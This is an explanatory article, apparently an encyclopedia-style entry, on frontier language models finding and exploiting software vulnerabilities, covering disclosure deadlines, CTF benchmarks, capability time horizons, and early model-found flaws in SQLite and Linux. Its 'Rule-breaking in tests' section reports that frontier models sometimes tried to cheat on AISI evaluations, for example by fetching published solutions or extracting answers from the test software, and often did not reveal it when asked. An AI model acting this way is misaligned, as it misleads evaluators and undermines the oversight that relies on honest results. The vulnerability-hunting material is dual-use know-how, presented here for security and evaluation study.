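# Zero-day discovery and exploitation by frontier language models, and the backlog of unpatched flaws

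## How software flaws are found, reported and repaired

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. Almost every large program contains some, and for decades finding them depended on a fairly small number of specialists and on automated testing tools. Since 2024, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of this work. They can now find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks for some of them. People still do most of the work of checking flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes, and they cannot keep up. This has created a backlog of flaws that someone has found but users are not yet protected from.

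### Flaws, exploits and patches

A programmer might write a catalogue program that public libraries install on their servers so that members can log in and renew loans. If the programmer reserves memory for a 50-character surname but forgets to make the program check the length of what a visitor types, a longer surname spills into neighbouring memory, where the program keeps other data. Usually the program then crashes, but someone who chose the extra characters carefully might get the server to run their own commands. The missing length check is the vulnerability, and the carefully built surname is an exploit, a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

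As long as the makers of the catalogue program do not know about the mistake, it is a zero-day, and no patch (a correction to the code) exists. Once they have announced the flaw and published a patch, it is an N-day, which is publicly known but can still be exploited at every library that has not installed the new version. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account of a model made by the AI company Anthropic, argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days and cause a large fraction of real-world harm. An attacker who compares the old code with the new can see where the makers added a length check.

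A flaw can count as a vulnerability even if it doesn't let an attacker take control of the server. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public list of flaws, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". A flaw that only let someone crash the catalogue by entering a surname would qualify because it would affect availability.

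The surname mistake is a memory-safety error: the program reads or writes memory that it should not access. Such errors are typical of programs written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer and are the languages of most operating systems and web browsers. People hunting for flaws can confirm these errors with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, a checker that developers build into a test copy of a program. It reports an illegal memory access at the moment it happens, even if the program would otherwise have kept running. Anyone who doubts a report can run the input that triggered the error. All 112 flaws that Anthropic reported in the Firefox browser after a search with an earlier model proved genuine, according to Carlini and colleagues. The tool does not establish how serious an error is, though, and many crashes are of no use to an attacker.

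Suppose the catalogue program has a second mistake. It checks that a visitor has logged in before displaying a loan record, but not whether the record belongs to that visitor, so any member can read any other member's borrowing history. The program doesn't crash or corrupt memory. This is a logic error, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a gap between what the code does and what its specification or security model requires. No general automatic check exists for such errors, because a checking tool would need a description of what each program is meant to do. A person has to read and judge each report, so reports of logic errors take much more work to verify than reports of memory errors.

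### Finding flaws before language models

The oldest way to find flaws is code review, in which a person reads the source code and looks for the assumptions each part makes. Experienced reviewers have shortcuts, such as looking up an old fix and searching for other places with the same mistake. Review can catch logic errors because a human reader knows what a login page, for example, is meant to do. But it is slow, and large projects contain far more code than anyone can read closely.

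Fuzzing looks for flaws without a person reading the code. A tool called a fuzzer feeds the program masses of random input while a monitor checks for crashes. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, has been tested this way with millions of randomly generated video files. Modern fuzzers such as AFL keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary those further. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. When security teams first deployed fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would use them too. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers did, but that fuzzers still became a standard part of defence.

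Fuzzers are poor at finding logic errors, and they also miss memory errors that lie behind a long series of conditions. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe a faulty line in OpenSC, a program for handling smart cards, that fuzzers had seldom reached because many conditions had to be met before the program would execute it. They also describe an error in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that appeared only after a very specific sequence of operations. A test that ran every line of that library and took every branch could still have missed it.

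Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. They attract many more searchers but also many weak reports, so the terms usually require finders to prove that a flaw exists. Anthropic's bounty requires a working proof of concept (an input or small program that demonstrates the flaw), and the company reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports produced by automated scanners or written by AI. Someone who reports a flaw to a project without a bounty can generally expect thanks and public credit.

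### From discovery to installation

Suppose an independent researcher finds the surname flaw. Before reporting it, the researcher should check that it is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. This step, called triage, involves reproducing the problem on a clean copy of the latest version, ideally with a second person doing the same. In a Firefox case from early 2026, one Anthropic researcher used a separate virtual machine to confirm a flaw that the company's model had found, and two colleagues then confirmed it again before the team filed a report.

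Judging how serious a flaw is can take longer than confirming that it exists. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that seemed harmless because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Only an attempt to build an exploit showed that the protection did not cover that code. This work needs specialists, and an organisation with many findings may have to hire them. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce its models' findings, rate their severity and write the reports.

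The finder then sends the report privately to whoever makes the software. Large companies have paid security response teams, while open-source projects rely on maintainers, the people responsible for the code, who are often volunteers with no security staff. The recipient has to triage the report again because they can't assume the finder is right. If nobody answers, the finder can turn to a vulnerability coordinator, an organisation that tries to reach the makers and bring the parties together. Anthropic's policy in 2026 was to do this after 30 days without a reply.

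The maintainer or the company's engineers then repair the flaw. The patch for the surname flaw might be a single line, but whoever writes it must be confident that it does not lock out members with long names, and should check the other boxes on the page for the same fault. Finders increasingly send a proposed patch with the report, which helps, but the maintainer still has to check it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing critical software, reports that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

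A patch in a project's source code still has to become a release that people can install. Many open-source programs reach users inside somebody else's product. If a firm sells libraries a system that includes an open-source catalogue program, it has to add the patch, test the system and issue its own update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products, calls this delay the upstream gap. Willis points out that, for users, the flaw is fixed only when the update is on their device.

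The last step, installing the fix, usually falls to someone who had no part in the earlier ones. At a library, this may be a part-time administrator who wants to test the update on a spare machine and then wait until the building closes. A phone may update itself overnight, but the operator of a power station cannot restart its systems whenever a patch appears. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by the user.

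Flaws can pile up at any of these stages, so a figure for "patched" flaws has to be read carefully. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws among the 5,087 it had reported to open-source projects. It counted a flaw as patched once maintainers had released a fix, whether or not users had installed it.

### Disclosure deadlines

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the makers about the flaw privately and publishes the details after an agreed period. If the researcher published the surname flaw at once, any attacker could use it before a patch existed. Keeping it secret indefinitely would give the makers little reason to hurry and leave the libraries unaware that they needed to protect themselves.

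The long-standing convention is to publish a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 45 days give users time to install the update before attackers can read a full description. If the makers of the catalogue program released a patch on day 20, the details would come out around day 65. If they had no patch by day 90, the details would normally come out anyway, which gives them a reason to meet the deadline. A patch released on day 90 could delay publication until day 135.

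Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, set the wait after a patch at 30 days instead of 45, so a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. A vendor that was nearly ready to release a patch could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the 90-day deadline for a patch fell to seven days. The security research company Trail of Bits follows the same 90+30 rule in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. Some deadlines are public. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. It names the product each flaw affects but does not describe the flaw.

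These periods made sense if nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime and attackers needed a while to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. Language models have weakened both assumptions. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, now considers it a reasonable, though imperfect, model that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. It now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut that to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The change can even delay publication. Unless the vendor asks for earlier publication, the details of a flaw patched on day 5 now normally come out on day 90, rather than on day 35 as under the old rule.

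Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. For flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, and the company will wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. For flaws reported in 2026, the deadline is 90 days and the wait after a patch is 45 days.

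### CVE records and severity ratings

When a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, with a number such as CVE-2014-12345, a brief description and references to further reports. The record's main use is to let administrators, software vendors and journalists be sure they mean the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises many organisations to assign numbers, including software companies, open-source foundations, bounty platforms and national response teams. The maker of the affected product usually has the first opportunity to assign one.

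A count of CVE records can differ from a count of flaws found. Assigners need some judgement to decide what counts as one flaw. Under the program's rules, two mistakes that do harm only in combination are one vulnerability, and assigners should consider whether each problem could be fixed independently of the other. The surname flaw and the loan-record flaw would get separate numbers. The catalogue also misses some repaired flaws, because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing any notice. Others use a GitHub Security Advisory, a separate kind of notice on the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and one flaw may have both an advisory and a CVE record.

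Severity ratings are low, medium, high and critical. They are often based on a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where high starts at 7.0 and critical at 9.0. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires an account, and how much damage it does. If anyone on the internet could take over the library's server through the surname box without logging in, the flaw would score near the top. The loan-record flaw exposes private data but requires a membership, and would score lower.

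The same flaw can receive different severity ratings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* distinguishes the ratings given by the model, the outside security firm and the maintainer, any of which may be missing. A count of "high-severity" flaws found by a model means little unless the reader knows whose rating it uses. For information on published flaws, many defenders have relied on the database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which used to aim to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE record. In April 2026 NIST restricted this work to records that meet certain criteria. The others stay in the database marked "Not Scheduled" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the body that assigned the CVE number has already given one.

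Silvanovich notes that a flaw's severity reflects how much it could harm users, not how likely attackers are to discover it. Severity alone is therefore an incomplete guide to what to repair first.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model only produces text, so to hunt for flaws it has to work as an agent, using tools over many steps. It opens a file, runs the program, reads the result and chooses what to do next. The software that supplies the tools and passes the results back is called the scaffold. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one that placed the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the agent a short instruction to look for a flaw. The agent then read code, formed a guess, tested it by running the program, and ended with either a report or a statement that it had found nothing. Many copies worked in parallel on different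 files, and a final agent screened out reports that were correct but trivial. A better scaffold can improve the results of an unchanged model, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together.

The token budget is the amount of text that a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It measures effort, much as hours do for a human researcher, and a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Effort can also be measured in dollars. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD, and the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. Because nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, the larger sum is the fairer price of the discovery. Budgets and scaffolds already made results harder to interpret when researchers were testing models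 on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles with a known answer.

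## 2023 to 2026: Capture-the-flag tests and what their success rates measure

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from competitions in which teams attack programs with deliberate flaws. Each program contains a secret string, the flag, and a team scores by retrieving it. These contests were an established way to teach and measure human skill before anyone tried them on language models. They are well suited to testing models because a short program can check the submitted flag, so no expert has to judge the answer.

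### Setting and grading a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. The agent receives a brief statement of the goal, some files and, in many tasks, the address of a server that runs the faulty program. In one task, a login page requires a one-time password. The page's code reveals an account name and password, and a type-checking mistake weakens the check on the one-time password. The agent's copy of the code contains a dummy flag and the real one is on the server, so the agent has to notice both flaws and build an exploit that uses them. A grading program awards 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else. Other tasks involve breaking a weak cipher or reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

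An agent that nearly solves a task scores nothing under this rule. To see how far agents got, Zhang and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file contains a particular flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 47% of these questions correctly but solved only 10% of the tasks when it wasn't given the questions.

Testers also need to know how hard each task is. Competition organisers often give harder puzzles more points, but they set the points before anyone has competed. Zhang and colleagues instead used the first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. It ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) relied heavily on these times to estimate how long other puzzles take people. When a reader objected that first solve times reflect the fastest team and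 not a typical expert, Peters agreed, and thought this might help explain why models had appeared so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming.

The success rate is the share of attempts that end with the right flag. Results vary by chance, so testers usually run each task several times. They can average the runs to estimate how often a single attempt works, or count a task as solved if any run succeeded. A task that a model solves in two runs out of five adds 0.4 to the number of solved tasks under the first method and 1 under the second. On Cybench, GPT-4o scored 12.5% with one attempt per task and 17.5% when Zhang and colleagues took the best of three.

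### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 40 tasks in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best single-attempt score, solving seven. When tasks were not broken into smaller questions, no model solved one that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken people about 25 hours.

Each agent could take 15 steps per attempt and kept only its last three steps in memory. Most models could read 6,000 tokens and write 2,000 at each step, so an attempt used at most about 120,000 tokens. The effect of the scaffold varied by model. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a more flexible terminal and took the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%.

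Less than two years later, the test could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had scored 89%. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its best models.

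### The AI Security Institute's suite

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models since November 2023. It uses private tasks and sorts them by how much experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels. The lowest is for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks. AISI kept a subset of 70 for comparisons over time, and only eight of those were expert tasks.

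According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% by December 2025. Progress on expert tasks was faster. No model could complete one before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

That 73% is an average over five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens in each run. With so few expert tasks, small differences between models mean little. In a set of eight tasks, a model that learned to solve one more reliably would gain 12.5 percentage points. The rise from zero to 73% is far too large to explain this way, but the difference between 70% and 75% is too small to rank two models.

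Success rates depend heavily on the token budget. AISI and the security company Irregular reran a subset of AISI's tasks with much higher limits than testers had normally allowed. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. Older models gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones. With the 50-million limit, an average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost under $60, although a full evaluation needs hundreds of runs.

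Testers make other choices that can raise a score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 71 of AISI's CTF tasks in which the model was told whether it had succeeded and could keep working after a wrong submission. They argue that testers should publish success as a curve over a range of budgets, because a single score partly reflects such rules. The scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools given to the model, also affects the score. In its trends report, AISI describes two weeks of work on one model's scaffold that raised the score by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved agent needed about 13% as many tokens as the original.

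### Time horizons

A success rate also depends on the mix of tasks, since adding harder ones can lower every model's score. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that applies it to software engineering.

AISI first assigns each task a human time, which is how long an expert takes to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. Each model then attempts the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI records how often it succeeds at each one. Success tends to fall as the human time rises, so AISI fits a smooth curve through the results and finds the task length at which the curve drops to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5,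 released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this means that with the same cap, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

The curve is a logistic one, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% to near zero. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes an expert time t is

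p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and k sets how steeply success falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/k). If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon at the 50% threshold has a horizon of only 15 minutes at the 80% threshold. The same model can therefore have two very different horizons, and a figure without its threshold is hard to interpret.

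The last step is to fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated this at eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, looking only at the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared.

The difference between the two doubling times compounds quickly. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would become 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would have grown 8-fold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

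The faster rate does not depend on one unusual model, since AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or about 4.3-fold growth a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used a 2-million-token budget and a 50% threshold, so its horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's 80% ones. At the 50% threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about three hours. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. In all these estimates the horizon was doubling in months rather than years, but the exact rate remains uncertain.

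### How the scale ran out

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did far better than expected from either of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell how much better, because its suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the cap.

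To estimate an 80% horizon, testers need some tasks that the model fails. If it almost always succeeds on even the longest tasks, its success rate never drops to 80% within the range of the data, and the true horizon could be a day or several weeks. AISI found that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The cap produced enough failures for a comparison with older models, but it did so by limiting what the strongest models could do. AISI also had few human timings for the six longest tasks, so the human times were least reliable for the tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

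The doubling time also depended on the token cap. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. For the best models, the estimated horizon was roughly two hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one. The 14-hour estimate should be read as an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task AISI had described in May.

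AISI attributes the effect to task length. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have the most to gain on those tasks.

### What a score leaves out

In a CTF task, the agent is guaranteed an exploitable flaw. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task to make sure of this. The Anthropic team that ran a thousand searches on OpenBSD had no such guarantee. The flag also removes most of the triage, because a correct string shows that the agent's exploit works. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at NIST and two universities, argues that results on CTF tasks and on planted or reproduced flaws do not establish how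 well a system performs against real software or how much human help it needs.

An agent that scores well on CTF tasks could still fail against a well-defended company. Most CTF tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines, and a mistake at one step can waste all the earlier work. AISI tests longer sequences separately in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. CTF tasks also usually have no security team, so an agent can keep trying different things without being noticed and shut out.

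Models can look more skilled than they are if they have memorised solutions, and written solutions to competition puzzles often end up on the internet, where they may become training data. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a separate set of tasks from a New York University student competition, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. They chose recent tasks for Cybench, and nearly all the successes in 2024 were on tasks published after the model's training data ended, although they could not rule out an effect from memorisation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026 the Cybench tasks had been public for at least two years, and newer models may have seen them in training, so some of the rise to 100% may reflect memorisation. AISI's private tasks are less exposed to this problem,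 and they show the same steep improvement.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that CTFs leave out any benefit to defenders, who can use the same models. A rise in scores therefore does not measure how much more dangerous the internet has become.

### Rule-breaking in tests

A correct flag is good evidence of skill only if the agent found it by the intended kind of work. AISI's tasks have rules about which systems an agent may touch and which methods it may use. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model examined sometimes tried to break these rules without being told to. For example, some searched for published solutions or tried to get the answer from the test software. An automatic grader that checks only the flag would count such a run as a success if it produced the correct flag.

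The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating for the five models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs). Many of these attempts may have failed. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had worked and the grader had accepted them all, cheating would have inflated its success rate over those runs by at most 14 points. But AISI detected the attempts with another language model, which may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

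This should affect AISI's published scores much less. Its staff read the transcripts by hand before publication, and to the best of its knowledge no successful rule-breaking has affected its reported results. The work is slow but has no easy substitute. AISI found that asking models whether they had done anything prohibited did not reliably reveal it, and that it often did not appear in their written reasoning. According to AISI, the problem "significantly affected" METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A CTF score published without this kind of check deserves less trust, especially if the model had internet access.

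### Uses that remain

A verified success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that retrieves the flag by legitimate means has the skill the task required, while a model that fails may only have run out of tokens or had a poor scaffold. CTF scores therefore still give a lower bound on ability. Even a saturated suite can show whether a new, cheaper model has reached a level that only the most expensive models had reached before.

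In July 2026 AISI used its suite to measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. It gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the strongest closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. These comparisons avoid the ceiling because none of the models was as strong as Mythos Preview. The open-weight models also matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks. The lag matters to defenders because a company can withdraw a closed model or monitor its users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after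 its release.

Testers can also use the tasks to measure how much a given level of skill costs. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. The figure usually falls at first as testers raise the budget, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that would fail anyway. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's advertised price.

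People can attempt the same puzzles, which lets researchers measure how much a model helps them. In RAND's research, novices and technically trained participants found the harder CTFs very difficult even with eight hours and help from the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now concludes that users without security expertise can solve all of those puzzles with AI agents that anyone can install.

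## 2024 to March 2026: The first unknown flaws found by models in real software

In 2024 researchers began to test agents on accidental flaws in software in use, as well as on puzzles. They started with flaws already in the CVE catalogue so that they could check whether the agent had exploited the right one.

### Known flaws, with and without a description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) recreated 15 known flaws in open-source software on isolated machines. Most were in web applications. The agent was GPT-4 with a browser, a terminal, web search and a few other tools, in a scaffold of 91 lines of code. Given the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts. A single attempt worked 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

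Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%), although it correctly identified five. Locating the flaws was therefore not the only difficulty, and the descriptions probably did more than tell the agent where to look.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf offered the likely explanation that the agent could have found public exploits through web search, using the descriptions it was given. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Rohlf reported finding such exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one of the flaws, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompt, code or the agent's output, so outsiders could not check how the agent had succeeded.

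The sample was also small, so each flaw moved the success rate by almost seven percentage points. It was limited to flaws that the researchers had managed to reproduce. These criticisms weaken the claim that GPT-4 could work out an attack on its own. But a real attacker also has a search engine, and an agent that could find and adapt a published exploit for about $9, the cost per success that Fang and colleagues calculated, would still be useful against unpatched systems.

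Members of the same group then tried to improve on the 7% by replacing the single agent with a team, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) described in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. One agent explored the website and made a plan, a second assigned the work, and specialists each tried one type of flaw using a few documents about it. The researchers tested the team on 14 web flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, and made sure the agents did not look them up online. In the paper's March 2025 revision, the team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 18% of single attempts. A lone GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws did about half as well over five attempts and about a quarter as well on single attempts.

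All 14 flaws already had CVE numbers and were unknown only to the agents, so they were not zero-days in the usual sense, despite the paper's title. The researchers also supplied login details where an attack required an account, and chose only sites with a flaw they could exploit by hand. Each site was therefore guaranteed to contain an exploitable flaw, as in a CTF task.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

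On 1 November 2024, Google announced what it believed to be the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The agent, Big Sleep, was a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and found the flaw in SQLite, an open-source database engine.

The team first narrowed the search for the agent (Google Project Zero, 2024). Attackers often exploit flaws similar to ones that developers have already fixed, and the team thought that looking for these would suit a language model better than an open-ended search. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent each remaining change with its explanatory note. It asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain in the current version.

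The agent found a flaw only loosely related to the change it started from. SQLite has a field that normally holds a column number but uses −1 to mark a special case. One function did not handle that case and could write data just before the start of a small array. The agent had only a vague idea of the problem when it began testing, and its first test failed because the build lacked a component the test needed. It switched to another component and crashed the program in a slightly different place than it had been investigating. It then explained the cause accurately and wrote a summary that the team considered almost ready to send.

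The crash was easy to notice because Google's researchers had given the agent a build with internal checks switched on. The researchers themselves worked out that in a normal build, the flaw would corrupt memory in a way an attacker could probably exploit. The agent did not write an exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before the faulty code reached an official release.

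Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw because OSS-Fuzz tested a build without the affected component and another set-up contained an older version of the function. Google's team then ran AFL on the right build for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw, but AFL is poorly suited to database queries because most random text is not a valid query. The team thought a fuzzer written for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. It described only one successful run and did not say how many had failed.

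### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. The competition used planted flaws, so successes could be counted against a known total. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, teams could not touch their systems after deploying them. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found one real flaw in SQLite, which gave Google the idea of testing Big Sleep on SQLite.

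Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, and the systems ran for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. They based most of them on old flaws but wrote them afresh, so that a model could not rely on a memorised answer.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Press reports at the time gave 77% and 61% because DARPA had first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The results count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so no single system necessarily did as well.

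The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. Maintainers had independently found and repaired one of the six C flaws. The teams produced 11 patches for real flaws, and CyberScoop reports that all of them were for Java.

DARPA's cost figure of about $152 is for each successful task, and one flaw could produce several successes for each team. Slides from the final, in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define a successful task as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct assessment of somebody else's report, or a bundle linking such results. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw. That includes the cost of patching, and much of the money was spent on several teams finding the same flaws,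 so one team working alone might spend less per flaw.

Fuzzers and human preparation also contributed to these results. Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, examined the code of all seven systems and found fuzzers in every one. In five of them, a model also analyzed the code and generated inputs meant to trigger a flaw. If an input came close but failed, a fuzzer could vary it to try to trigger the flaw. The other two systems relied on fuzzers to trigger flaws and used models in supporting roles, such as writing the first inputs. People had already prepared the small programs that a fuzzer needs to feed input to each project that counted towards the score.

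Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability, so the ranking is a poor guide to which method was best at finding flaws. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why two of the leading systems stalled.

Patches were harder to get right than proofs. Two of the teams got fewer than a third of their patches right, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad ones on a few projects. The organisers checked patches by hand after the competition, because a patch can stop a particular crash and pass the project's tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

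### A flaw in Linux and the cost of false reports

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025). He gave OpenAI's o3 some code to read and asked for a report. The model had no fuzzer, scaffold or other tools, and it could not run the program.

The code came from ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw there by hand. In such a flaw, a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it, when it may contain something else. To see if o3 could find the same flaw, Heelan selected about 3,300 relevant lines of code, explained what ksmbd does and told the model to look for use-after-free errors.

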